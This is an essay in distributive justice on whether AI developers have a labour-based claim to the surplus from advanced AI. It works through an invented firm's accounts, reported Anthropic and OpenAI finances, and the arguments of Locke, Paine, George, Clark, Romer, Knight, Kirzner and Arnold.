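# Do AI developers have a labour-based claim to the surplus from advanced AI? Desert, entitlement, the difference principle and the windfall clause

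## What the surplus from AI is, and the kinds of claim made on it

The dispute over who should own the profits of advanced AI belongs to the theory of distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy that deals with who should have what, and why. In the simplest case, a company trains an AI model that earns far more than it cost, and someone must own the difference. An old and natural answer is that the difference belongs to whoever did the work. The people who build AI models certainly work, but they use books, web pages, computer code and scientific papers that other people wrote, and they pay nothing for much of this material.

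How strong a claim the developer has to the surplus affects how one judges plans to share it, such as the windfall clause (a binding promise an AI firm makes in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits) or public ownership stakes in AI companies. If the developer has a strong claim, these plans would have it give up money that is already its own. If it has a weak claim or none, they determine who gets money that nobody in particular had earned.

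### Surplus and economic rent

The surplus is what remains of a developer's revenue after paying for labour, materials and equipment and giving investors an ordinary return, which is roughly what they could expect from other ventures of similar risk. Investors would not invest for less, so the ordinary return counts as a cost, even though accountants report it as part of profit.

Take an invented developer, the example firm, with revenue of $100 billion a year.

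| Where the revenue goes | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Wages | 15 |
| Chips and power | 45 |
| Ordinary return to investors | 15 |
| Surplus | 25 |

An accountant would report a profit of $40 billion. The argument is about the last 25.

Economists call money of this kind economic rent, which is payment to the owner of something beyond what is needed to bring it into use. The standard example is a field at the edge of a growing town. The field would be there whatever anyone paid for it, so what the tenant pays for the bare land is rent. A singer who would happily perform for $50,000 but gets $5 million also collects rent, nearly all of it because of an unusual voice. The example firm's surplus fits the definition because the staff would have come for 15 and the investors for another 15, so the further 25 wasn't needed to attract anyone. That surplus may come from skill, a trade secret, a shortage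 of chips or customers who find switching inconvenient. Calling it rent is a claim about what would have happened without the payment, and doesn't settle whether the owner may keep it.

The size of the surplus depends on how risky the investment was. Suppose $15 billion were only what a safe investment of the same size would pay, and investors had given the firm a three-in-eight chance of paying any return at all. Leaving aside the possible loss of their capital, they would have wanted a return of $40 billion if the firm succeeded, since three-eighths of 40 is 15. The firm has $40 billion left after wages, chips and power, so there would be no surplus. Looking only at the winners of a risky race therefore overstates the rent. In the example firm, the ordinary return of $15 billion already includes the premium for risk, and the surplus is the remaining $25 billion.

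The surplus is also much smaller than the whole benefit of the model. A law firm that pays $1 million for a model and saves $3 million keeps $2 million that never appears in the developer's accounts. Competition shifts more of the benefit to customers by lowering prices, so a developer with close rivals may never have much surplus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off the revenue growth of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the third quarter of 2026.

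### How developers make a large model

A developer first collects an enormous amount of text, and often images and sound, much of it copied from the public web. It chooses a design for a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows, a program measures the error, and the computer shifts every adjustable number slightly to make the error smaller. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months, which accounts for a good part of the spending on chips and power. The trained network continues text fluently but is not yet much of an assistant, so the developer refines it using examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and practice on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

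The example firm paid its engineers, its chip suppliers and its electricity company. It paid nothing for most of the public text and code in its training data, or for published methods such as the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which researchers at Google described in an open paper in 2017. The table has no row for these free inputs. A price of zero shows only that the firm could get them without paying, and nothing in the accounts shows how much of the $100 billion depends on them.

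### How much of the surplus exists so far

The example firm is richer than any real AI developer whose finances are public. The best source on a real developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2.

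Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the amended figures for the three months to the end of September. Revenue was $16.96 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost more than long ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity. Its "adjusted" margin, which Nolan says excludes the charity charge and staff pay in shares, was 15 percent of revenue, or about $2.5 billion.

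Neither number is the surplus. Pay in shares is still pay, so it has to be deducted. The charity charge looks more like a use of surplus than a cost of earning it, so it can reasonably be added back. That gives roughly $1.4 billion, from which investors still need their ordinary return. Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At an illustrative 10 percent a year, the ordinary return on that would be $3.5 billion a quarter. Most of the money was still in hand and could earn interest, which narrows the gap, but the quarter probably still yielded no surplus. This calculation may understate the surplus, because part of the computing bill goes on models that have not yet earned anything, so a quarter's accounts charge current products with some of the costs of future ones.

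This is also why commentators could disagree about whether Anthropic makes money. Mowshowitz calls it profitable and points to $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, calls it unprofitable under standard accounting rules, which produced a first-half net loss of more than $80 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of that loss came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Investors' optimism raised the expected price of the shares, which increased what the company owed on paper.

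The example firm's computing costs, as a share of revenue, are fairly close to Anthropic's. By Tully's figures, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion second-quarter revenue on computing, or 48 percent, compared with 45 percent for the example firm. Anthropic's share for the first half of the year was higher, about 55 percent, based on the $8.945 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

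OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is further from a surplus. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of sales. These figures come from press reports of what the company told investors, not from a securities filing. OpenAI also counts some sales through partners more narrowly than Anthropic does, so the two companies' revenues aren't exactly comparable.

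Investors, then, have paid mostly for expected future profit. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which Ortutay equates with a value of $1.5 trillion for the whole company. To earn buyers 10 percent a year on that value from steady profits, the company would have to make $150 billion annually, about fifteen times its annualized adjusted third-quarter profit. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that on November 19, the first day of trading, the price reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, before falling to around $95 by mid-afternoon. The rise in the company's value from the offer price to that day's peak was at least twenty times the example firm's yearly surplus, and no new model or set of accounts prompted it.

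The expected surplus could fail to arrive. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and Tully found that 70 percent by value of the main contracts in the original filing allowed no cancellation. If the surplus does arrive, the share price complicates the argument about who should have it. Someone who bought at $83 paid in advance for the profits that investors expected, so if exactly those profits come in, this buyer gets only an ordinary return. The gain from the surplus went to whoever held shares while the price rose, and some of them may have sold by the time anyone proposes to share it.

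### Who "the developer" is

The term "developer" covers the researchers and engineers who design and train the models, the founders who started and steer the company, the shareholders who own it, and the company itself, which is a legal person. A claim to have earned the money through labour fits some of these claimants much better than others.

Anthropic's share structure separates control of the company from a claim on its profits unusually clearly. Its seven founders control, through a jointly owned company, a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters but has no economic rights. Other employees get a class of share with a few limited votes and no economic rights. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects the majority of the board, through another class of share without economic rights. The profits go to holders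 of ordinary shares, which anyone can buy, and of a non-voting version that mainly business partners hold. Founders and staff share in the profits only to the extent that they also own ordinary shares. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range*, reports that Amazon and Google together stood to own over a quarter of the company.

If two such shareholders together own exactly a quarter of the example firm, $6.25 billion of each year's surplus belongs to them. They may have contributed money, chips and data centres, but the table already includes payment for these in the rows for equipment and the ordinary return. The researchers trained the model, so a labour-based claim to the surplus fits them far better than it fits someone who recently bought shares.

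A defender of the shareholders could reply that the researchers signed contracts giving the company their work in exchange for pay, and the company belongs to its shareholders, so whatever claim the researchers had has passed to them. This may well be right for some kinds of claim, but not for claims of desert, which can't be transferred. A novelist who deserves a prize can give away the prize money, but she is still the person who deserves the prize.

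### Desert, entitlement and other grounds

That example rests on a distinction between desert and entitlement. Desert is a claim to a reward based on something about the person or what they did, independent of any rules. Entitlement is a right to a holding based on how the person acquired it or on valid rules that assign it to them, whether or not they deserve it. People often have one without the other. A lottery winner is entitled to the jackpot but did nothing to deserve it. A nurse who cared for an old man for ten years may deserve part of his estate but isn't entitled to any of it if his will leaves everything to a nephew.

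A desert claim to the $25 billion rests on the researchers' effort, their skill or the value of what they made. One person can deserve more than another, and desert claims raise difficult questions about talent, luck and timing. An entitlement claim rests on how the firm came to hold the money. It bought its chips, hired its staff by agreement and sold its product to willing customers. The claim requires every step in that history to have been legitimate, but it doesn't require anyone to have worked especially hard.

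Other claims on the same money do not depend on labour. Some are based on need, so a person without medicine may have a claim on some of the surplus simply because they are ill. Others are based on good consequences. An economist might say that firms should keep the 25 because the hope of such gains leads to better models, or that a government should tax it because a tax on true rent does not discourage anyone from doing what they would otherwise have done. Both arguments depend on the effects of a rule, and either could be right even if the developer deserved all of the money.

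Legal title is a separate kind of claim. Under present law, the surplus goes to the company, and through it to the shareholders, subject to tax. That doesn't show that the law should be as it is, and companies sometimes accept wider duties than the usual rules impose. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects and against a stated public purpose.

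### What a labour-based argument must show

Set out in steps, the argument that the developer has a claim to the surplus because it did the work looks like this:

1. People who produce something by their labour thereby gain a claim to it, or to a reward for it.
2. This claim reaches the surplus, and not only a wage.
3. The contributions of other people, including those whom the developer did not pay, do not defeat the claim.
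4. So the developer has a labour-based claim to the surplus.

Most people will accept some version of step 1, but on its own it may support a claim to no more than the $15 billion the example firm already pays its staff. Someone who mows a lawn for an agreed $40 has a claim to $40 and no more, even if the tidy lawn helps to sell the house.

Step 2 therefore depends on showing what the wage leaves out. One argument is that makers own what they make, so everything the model earns belongs to its makers until they trade it away. Another is that people deserve the value they add, and that the researchers added more than 15. The first argument could support a claim to the whole surplus, while the second requires working out how much of the value came from the researchers and how much from the chips, the data or the lack of competitors.

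The unpaid text, code and methods matter at step 3, where "defeat" can mean more than one thing. These contributions might cancel the developer's claim altogether, if the firm had no right to use them. They might only reduce it. If they accounted for a fifth of the surplus, for example, the developer would still have a claim to $20 billion. Or they might leave it untouched, if their authors gave them away freely and lost nothing when the firm used them.

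If the argument fails at any of these steps, it doesn't follow that someone else is entitled to the money. Suppose step 2 fails and the researchers have no claim beyond their pay. The writers of the training data would still need an argument that the $25 billion is theirs, and so would the public. Any argument from labour would have to pass the same steps.

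## 1689 to 1797: Locke and Paine on labour as a title to property

People have probably always felt that working on a thing makes it theirs. The version of this idea that philosophers and lawyers still argue about comes from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* of 1689. In chapter 5, Locke asks how one person could come to own land or acorns without first asking everyone else, if God gave the earth to all people in common.

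### Locke's argument

In sections 25 and 26, Locke begins with a world in which nobody has more right than anyone else to what nature produces. Food is no use until someone eats it, and then nobody else can have it. People therefore need some way to take things out of the common. Locke argues in section 28 that this can't be universal consent, because people would have starved while waiting for it.

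Locke holds in section 27 that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", which was never part of the common. He takes it to follow that each person's labour is their own too. Someone who picks an apple mixes their labour with it, joining something private to something common, and from then on nobody else has a right to the apple. In section 32 he extends this to land, saying that a person may own as much as they till, plant and can use the product of.

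Locke sets two limits on how much anyone can take. The first is a rule against waste, in sections 31, 37 and 38. A person whose fruit rots has taken more than their share, and a neighbour may use a field whose crop its owner leaves to perish. The second, now called the Lockean proviso, is in section 27, where Locke says labour gives title "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". In section 33 he gives the example of a man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the next man a whole river. The words "at least" leave it unclear whether labour gives title only when this condition is met, or whether it clearly does then and might otherwise. The legal scholar Wendy Gordon, in *A Property Right in Self-Expression* (1993), also finds in Locke a duty to share with people in extreme need. On her reading, even a perfect title to the example firm's $25 billion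 would not let the firm ignore them.

Locke argues that money lets people accumulate more without waste. In section 46 a man trades plums that would have rotted for nuts that will keep, then trades the nuts for a piece of metal whose colour he likes. He has wasted nothing, and he may accumulate metal without limit. Locke concludes in section 50 that people have tacitly agreed to unequal possessions by agreeing to use money. The rule against waste therefore does not limit the firm's surplus, however large it grows. But Locke adds in the same section that under governments the laws regulate property, and he says in section 45 that communities settled by agreement the property that labour had begun. His theory therefore does not rule out a new tax or ownership rule as readily as some of his admirers suppose.

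### Why labour should give title

On a literal reading of Locke, the labourer owns the apple because something of the labourer's is now in it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this view in 1974. Someone who pours their can of tomato juice into the sea, so that it spreads evenly through the water, loses the juice and doesn't come to own the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* entry reports that Jeremy Waldron argued in 1983 that the idea of mixing labour is itself incoherent, because labour is an action and nobody can mix an action, such as a cook's stirring, with an object.

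An essay on Libertarianism.org, *John Locke*, replies that tomato juice isn't labour and that Locke never had molecules in mind. This is true but doesn't explain the metaphor of mixing labour with things. Simmons gives a better account in *The Lockean Theory of Rights* (1992), where he treats labour as the activity of bringing outside things into line with our plans. On this view, someone who takes a gatherer's apples disrupts what she was doing with them, whether or not her labour is literally mixed into the fruit. The person who poured the juice had no plan for the sea. If there had been a plan, Gordon would apply the proviso: an artist who dyes part of a bay might reasonably keep boats out of the coloured patch if sailors have equally good water elsewhere, but nobody could claim an ocean on those terms.

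This rescue works, I think it fair to say on Simmons's behalf, only by giving up mixing.

The argument now depends on the purpose behind the work and the absence of harm to others. Van der Vossen, writing in Liberty Fund's *John Locke on Commercial Society* (2021), accepts that "Metaphors aren't arguments" but thinks Locke was still right that we own the fruits of our labour because the labour is ours. A trained model fits this version well, since every stage of its making follows the developer's plan. But this version supports only a claim to the model and does not determine how much money the model should bring in.

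Locke also appeals to value. In section 40 he compares an acre of wheat with an acre lying wild and credits labour with nine-tenths of the useful product, then raises the figure to 99 hundredths. In section 37 he adds that a man who gets from ten enclosed acres what a hundred wild ones would yield has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. If adding value gives title, pouring tomato juice into the sea gives no title to it, because the juice doesn't improve the sea. Waldron's objection no longer applies either, since a person can make a thing more valuable without mixing anything into it.

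Scholars dispute whether Locke meant this as a basis for ownership. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable* denies that he inferred rights from value, while another Law & Liberty essay holds that by labour he meant value-producing work, mental as well as physical. A bigger worry is that the arithmetic can credit labour and land with more than the whole harvest. Suppose a wild acre yields one bushel and a worked acre ten. Without labour, the worked acre loses nine bushels, so labour seems to account for nine-tenths of the harvest. But without land there is no harvest, so by the same method land accounts for all of it. Russell, in *Locke on Land and Labor*, defends Locke against a related criticism by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, but grants that labour produces nothing by itself. The example firm has the same problem, because it needs both its researchers and the public text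 to have a language model to sell.

Even if labour did create nearly all the value, it would matter whose labour it was. In section 43, Locke says the labour in a loaf of bread includes the work of the people who trained the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber, as well as the baker's. A similar list for an AI model would include chipmakers, power workers, and many writers and programmers, most of whom the firm did not pay.

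A commentator in Liberty Matters (2021) describes a more practical version of the argument, in which property rights encourage people to work, which creates value for everyone. This version gives little support to a claim on the surplus, since nobody needed the extra $25 billion to take part.

The remaining reading rests on effort. Locke says in section 34 that God gave the world to the "Industrious and Rational", and he condemns the person who wants "the benefit of another's Pains". Hughes (1988), in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*, calls a view of this kind the avoidance theory, which holds that people should get something for labouring because they would rather not do it. Pouring out a can of juice takes hardly any effort, and even a year spent pouring juice into the sea would earn no reward. A reward for effort also doesn't require mixing labour with anything. But Hughes points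 out the odd result that people who enjoy their work would deserve nothing for it. Many AI researchers would then have no claim based on effort.

The surplus is also a poor measure of effort. If a rival cut its prices next year, the example firm's surplus might fall from $25 billion to $5 billion while its staff worked the same hours. It is hard to see how they could deserve five times as much in the first year for the same effort. Wages can reward effort, and the firm has already paid $15 billion in wages.

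### The servant's turfs

In section 28, Locke says that where he shares a common right with other people, "the Turfs my Servant has cut" become his own property, just like the grass his horse eats and the ore he digs himself. The servant cut the turfs, but they belong to the master, and Locke calls the labour "mine".

The natural explanation is that the master bought the labour with a wage. An AI company owns the models its engineers train for the same reason. This contractual title may be perfectly valid, but it doesn't transfer the engineers' desert to the company.

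The passage is also a problem for Locke's defenders. The Libertarianism.org essay holds that he thought of labour as inalienable, part of a person's ownership of themselves. If so, the servant could not have sold it. One could answer that the servant keeps the labour and agrees to hand over the turfs, but then the master's title comes from the agreement, and Locke was wrong to call the labour the master's.

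Locke's example of the horse also applies to AI. He gives the grass that a horse bites to the horse's owner, and computers likewise carry out most of the operations in a training run. A defender of the firm could say that title goes to whoever organises and pays for the work. This rule is coherent, but it counts a shareholder who did none of the work as a labourer, while much of the theory's appeal came from its original example of a man picking his own apples.

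A wage agreement also depends on what the worker could have done instead. A servant whose master had fenced off the whole common would have nowhere to cut turfs for himself. Leading AI researchers have far better options, since they can join a rival company or start one. Someone paid by the hour to rate a model's answers may have fewer.

### What the firm laboured on

Locke's argument applies only to labour that starts with something unowned or owned in common. The example firm bought its chips and electricity from other owners, so the remaining candidates are the text and code it copied, the published methods it used, and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

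Much of the text is not a common, because living people wrote it and hold rights in it. Locke argues in section 34 that nobody should meddle with what another's labour has already improved, so the firm may have owed these people payment. The later disputes over training data are partly about this question. Old books are closer to a common. Open-source code, which programmers release for anyone to use on stated conditions, resembles the English village common that Locke describes in section 35. People share that land under the law, and nobody may enclose it without the other commoners' consent.

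Locke himself did not apply his theory of property to writing. According to *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (Chatterjee, 2022), he objected in a 1694 memorandum to exclusive rights in books that had been in print for fifty years, but did not connect this objection to his theory.

Hughes nevertheless thinks the theory suits ideas better than land. A fenced field keeps everyone else out, but any number of people can use an idea at once, and new ideas often help others find more. The firm's training run leaves every web page available to rivals, much as Locke's drinker leaves the river for others, and it produces weights that nobody had before.

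Hughes argues that some ideas, like the Pythagorean theorem, are too important for anyone to remove from the common, and that others become so as society comes to depend on them. He gives the example of "aspirin", a brand name that lost some of its legal protection after people came to rely on it. On this view, the general method behind language models should stay common, but a developer could own a particular set of weights. The developer's claim would weaken as more people came to rely on the model, which is also when the surplus would probably be largest.

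Gordon is more worried about that kind of dependence. She imagines an inventor whose health-giving enzyme goes into the drinking water and leaves some people unable to digest ordinary food without it. The ingredients are still plentiful, but a right to stop others making the enzyme would starve people who could digest ordinary food before. Her milder case is a mathematician who must keep using Roman numerals after everyone else has changed to Arabic ones. A scientist who could no longer check results in her field without a privately owned model would have a similar complaint. An illustrator who only lost customers to the model would have no such complaint, because Gordon's proviso protects people's use of the common and not their income.

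Gordon would sometimes allow payment where she would not allow a right to exclude. If the inventor of the symphony had made every composer $100 richer, she says, he could charge each of them up to $100 and leave none worse off. Charging a law firm for a model that saves it three times the price would also pass this test. So a developer could collect a very large surplus from business customers without breaching the proviso, as long as each gained at least as much as it paid.

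The philosopher Seana Shiffrin draws a conclusion much less favourable to private ownership from the fact that ideas don't run out. As Chatterjee explains, Shiffrin takes Locke to permit private ownership only where people could not otherwise use a thing. An apple, for example, has to belong to someone before it can feed anyone. But everyone can use a method or a text together, so there is no such reason to take it out of the common. The same seems true of model weights, which anyone with suitable chips could copy and run. If everyone did, competition would push the price of the model's answers down towards the cost of running it, and most of the surplus would vanish.

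In *Lockean Property and Literary Works*, Peterson (2008) notes that much depends on what counts as using a work. An author who wants to live off a book needs to be able to stop others selling it, but Shiffrin doesn't seem to count earning an income as part of the book's full use. She also allows that royalties or some other payment could encourage authors without giving them strong property rights. For the example firm, a royalty that covered its costs would be enough, and nothing in Shiffrin's argument would entitle it to the surplus as well.

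Peterson's own answer is that Shiffrin neglects the right of makers to what they have made. This supports the firm's claim, since it certainly made the weights, but the support is weaker if the right belongs only to people who create something from nothing. Peterson concedes that such cases may be extremely rare among books, and a model trained on other people's writing is further from being created from nothing than most books are.

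Chatterjee's reply distinguishes copyright from patents. Copyright stops people from copying a work but lets someone who independently writes something similar use it freely, whereas a patent stops even an independent inventor. Chatterjee concludes that Shiffrin's argument defeats the Lockean case for patents but not the one for copyright, because copyright takes nothing out of the common. She thinks Locke's general theory of property is implausible, and says most philosophers do too.

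Her distinction gives the firm its best Lockean case. By keeping its weights secret, the firm prevents copying but leaves others free to train their own models. It may sell access at whatever price customers will pay, and its surplus lasts until rivals catch up. This entitlement is real but weaker than it looks, because if rivals fail to catch up because they can't get chips, the firm is profiting from a shortage that its labour didn't create.

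### Paine's ground-rent

For Locke, a farmer who improves a field comes to own the whole field. Thomas Paine, a radical writer who had taken part in the American and French revolutions, thought this gave the farmer too much. In his 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, he agreed that the earth began as common property and that cultivation had multiplied its value tenfold. But nobody made the earth, and the farmer made only the improvement, so Paine held that the farmer should own only "the value of the improvement". Since the improvement can't be separated from the soil, he proposed that the owner keep the land and pay the community a ground-rent for the value of the unimproved earth.

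Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich and poor alike would receive it, because it was compensation for a lost inheritance and not charity. He based his figures for England on an estimate by the prime minister, William Pitt, that the nation's property was worth £1,300 million. Paine assumed that a thirtieth of this, about £43.3 million, passed to new owners by death each year. He would take a tenth of the £30 million going to direct heirs and a fifth of the £13.3 million going to everyone else. This would raise about £5.67 million a year, or 0.44 percent of the national property. Pensions for 400,000 older people would cost £4 million, and grants to 90,000 young adults £1.35 million. The remaining £316,666 would support younger people who were blind or lame.

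Applying the rule to the example firm means deciding how much of the model's value is improvement and how much came from what the firm found ready for use. Paine's figure for land suggests that nine-tenths is improvement. Someone who gives more weight to the inherited writing and methods might say half.

| Share due to improvement | Firm owes, $ billion | Firm keeps, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 2.5 | 22.5 |
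| Half | 12.5 | 12.5 |

These sums divide only the surplus, because the rest of the revenue covers costs. If the firm owed a tenth of its revenue instead, it would pay $10 billion and keep $15 billion of the surplus. If it owed half its revenue, it would owe twice the surplus. Nobody has a good way to find the right fraction. Hughes describes an American case about a film that had copied a small part of a play. The courts gave the play's owners 20 percent of the film's profits, although one of the judges, Learned Hand, called the problem strictly "insoluble". The same fraction of the surplus would cost the example firm $5 billion.

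Paine's practical scheme also would not reach the holdings of a company such as Amazon or Google, because it collects when an owner dies and companies don't die. It would reach the estates of individual shareholders.

The more basic difficulty is that ground-rent compensates people for losing the use of land. A landless labourer can't farm a field that someone else has fenced, but people can still read a page after a developer has copied it. Someone also wrote the page, so if the developer owes anyone for it, the author has a better claim than the public at large, unless the work is old enough or free enough to belong to everybody.

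Paine has another argument that avoids this difficulty. He says that a person alone on an island, or even a continent, could never become rich. Anything people accumulate "beyond what a man's own hands produce" comes from living in society, and they owe part of it back. This argument applies to an AI developer that depends on schools, courts, published science and text written by the public. It also applies to a supermarket chain, so it gives no reason to single out AI, except that the sums may be larger. Nor does it set the amount owed, since "a part" could mean one percent or ninety.

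Paine suspected that many fortunes came from paying workers too little for what they produced. He doubted that anyone could match wages exactly to the profits that labour brings in, and proposed that society hold the difference in a common fund for the workers' old age.

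## From 1879: paying each contributor the value of its product

Paine wanted landowners to pay the community for land in its natural state. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), the American journalist Henry George wanted them to pay much more, because he thought most of a city plot's value comes from the people who live around it.

George imagines a settler on an empty prairie. One spot is as good as the next, so nobody would pay him anything for his land. Then other families build nearby, a blacksmith opens a forge, and in time the farm lies in the middle of a city. The soil yields no more wheat than before, but the land is now valuable enough to make its owner rich, and it would be even if he had done nothing. *Significant Paragraphs from Progress and Poverty*, a later abridgement, covers this in the chapter "Land Rent Grows as Community Develops". Econlib's review of the book explains that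 George thought a single tax on land values could fund the whole government, and that he blamed private capture of those values for severe poverty in the richest cities.

Suppose $5 billion of the example firm's surplus comes from cheap power contracts that it signed before other companies wanted electricity in the same place. The firm did no more to make that power scarce than the settler did to build the city. The other $20 billion depends on a model that people had to design and train, and George held that people fully own what they make. His case against landlords therefore doesn't apply to most of the surplus, unless the knowledge behind the model is a kind of land.

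*Economic essays*, a volume in honour of the American economist John Bates Clark, quotes him as calling George's tax "the quintessence of robbery". The state had told people that they could put their capital into land, and they had done so. Someone who bought the example firm's shares at a price that already included the expected surplus could make the same complaint. But this is a complaint about a broken promise, and it doesn't show that anyone earned the rent.

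### What competition pays

Paine had doubted that anyone could match wages to what labour brings in. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), Clark argued that competition does this without anyone trying. In a market without friction, he argued, each worker and each unit of capital would receive "the amount of wealth which that agent creates".

Suppose a farmer pays workers $30 a day and one more worker would add $35 worth of wheat a day. The farmer and the neighbours keep hiring until the wage rises or the next worker adds less. If the last worker adds only $25, the farmer lets someone go. The wage settles at the marginal product of labour, which is the output that would be lost if one worker left and the rest rearranged themselves as well as possible. Because the workers are interchangeable, none of them can hold out for more.

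Clark was less clear about whether this outcome is just than his reputation suggests. Fiorito and Vatiero point out that he never explicitly made productivity the standard of justice, and that he even asked whether paying people their product is "in the highest sense just". Yet he wrote so often of honesty and rewards that they have little doubt he thought it was.

A standard formula for output shows why his rule is attractive:

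Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is the state of knowledge about how to use them. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Let K and L each be 100 and A be 1, which makes output 100. Taking away one worker lowers output by about 0.7, so each worker gets 0.7 and the hundred workers get 70. Taking away one unit of capital lowers output by about 0.3, so capital gets 30. The two payments add up to the whole output.

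Locke's arithmetic measures the contributions of labour and land by removing each entirely, so together they come to more than the whole harvest. Clark's method removes one unit at a time, and the resulting shares add up to the whole product.

These payments add up to the whole product, leaving no surplus. As *Economic essays* explains, Clark eliminated pure profit by imagining a static society, in which prices equal costs and the only incomes are wages and interest. In such a society the example firm would take in $75 billion, not $100 billion. Elsewhere, Clark gave the entrepreneur whatever is left after everyone else's share, but one essay in *Economic essays* finds this inconsistent with his own rule.

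### The bill for an idea

This method runs into a problem if someone owns A and asks for its marginal product too. A one percent fall in A lowers output by one percent, so the method that gave labour 70 and capital 30 would give the owner of A all 100.

| Input | Marginal product | Payment for all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.3Y/K | 0.3Y |
| Labour | 0.7Y/L | 0.7Y |
| The idea | Y/A | Y |

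The bill comes to 2Y, and there is only Y to pay it with.

The reason is that a second factory needs more workers and machines but not a second copy of the idea. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this fact in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). He describes technology as nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and as partly excludable, meaning that its owner can to some extent keep others from using it. He shows that price-taking competition, in which no seller can influence the price, is then unsustainable, so sellers of new technology must have some monopoly power. Romer's *Are Nonconvexities Important For Understanding Growth?* (1990) adds that the problem is common in private markets, because firms can exclude others well enough to make most innovation a private business.

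An AI developer's profit depends on keeping others from copying its model weights as well as on having a good model. If anyone could copy the weights, a developer that had spent $10 billion on training would never recover that money.

Suppose the example firm's output follows a formula like the one above, with staff, chips and capital as the inputs. This is a simplification, since some of the staff's work goes into creating the idea. At the firm's prices, those inputs together add the full $100 billion but receive only $75 billion. Wages are a fifth of the costs, so Clark's rule would pay the staff $20 billion instead of $15 billion. But if rivals could freely use the same model, prices would fall until the same output brought in only $75 billion. The staff's $15 billion would then be their full product, and nobody would have a surplus. The $25 billion exists only because the firm can keep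 rivals from using the model, so marginal productivity can't justify it.

Exclusion may still be good, because without it few firms would pay for research. But the rows for wages, equipment and the ordinary return already include the cost of research and a premium for risk, so this argument supports prices that bring in $75 billion. Romer does offer the firm's defenders some support, since he concludes that markets put too little talent into research. Innovators may well create more benefit than they collect, but this also applies to the researchers who published the transformer design.

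### Profit as a reward for risk and discovery

Other defenders of profit accept that it isn't a marginal product and justify it on other grounds. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A shipping company knows roughly how often ships sink and can buy insurance, so the danger becomes an ordinary cost. But in 2018 nobody could have calculated the odds that a language model would bring in $100 billion a year. The founders of a firm facing that kind of uncertainty promise staff a wage and suppliers a price, and the owners take whatever is left, which may be nothing.

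Knight's distinction makes the surplus harder to identify. When nobody knows the odds, there is no agreed premium for bearing the uncertainty, and people who look back on a success tend to set that premium too low. Still, facing uncertainty is a weak basis for desert. A man who bets his house on a stranger's tip faces a lot of uncertainty, but few people would say he deserves his winnings. Knight also suspected that entrepreneurs as a group lose money because people overrate their own luck. If he was right, society gets new ventures without having to pay a surplus for them.

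Foresight is a better basis, if one can tell it from luck. If 1,024 investors each make ten guesses at even odds, about one of them will get all ten right by chance and appear to have foresight. A developer that bet early on large models may have understood something its rivals missed, or it may be one firm among many that happened to guess right. A long record of correct and unusual bets would help to settle this, but most AI companies have made only a few very large bets.

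In *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989), Israel Kirzner, an economist of the free-market Austrian school, argued that an opportunity nobody has noticed does not yet exist in any sense that matters. On his view, the person who notices it brings it into being and may keep it under the principle of finders, keepers, so the gain takes nothing from anyone else's share. George had taken the opposite view in a note to later editions of *Progress and Poverty*, where he rejected patents on the grounds that whatever someone discovers must already have existed.

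Kirzner's argument fits the example firm's early profits fairly well, because rivals could read the same papers and web pages but didn't see what the firm saw. It fits later profits badly, because everyone knows about the opportunity once the first $25 billion has appeared in the accounts. If the surplus continues after that, it is probably because rivals can't get chips or customers can't easily leave.

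The philosopher N. Scott Arnold defended profit more modestly in *Why Profits Are Deserved* (1987). He argued that people deserve the rewards an institution offers when they serve its purpose, as the fastest runner deserves the medal. Markets exist to move resources to where consumers want them. Entrepreneurs profit by noticing misplaced resources and moving them, so they deserve those profits.

This is desert under a set of rules, and it doesn't show that the rules are good. If a government doubled the tax on profits, the winners would deserve a smaller prize. The argument also fails where a firm profits by keeping resources out of their best use. Suppose a firm charges a dollar for an answer that costs it ten cents to produce. A student who would have paid fifty cents goes without, although the answer was worth more to her than it would have cost the firm. Some of the firm's surplus comes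 from such pricing, and on Arnold's own account of what markets are for, the firm doesn't deserve that part.

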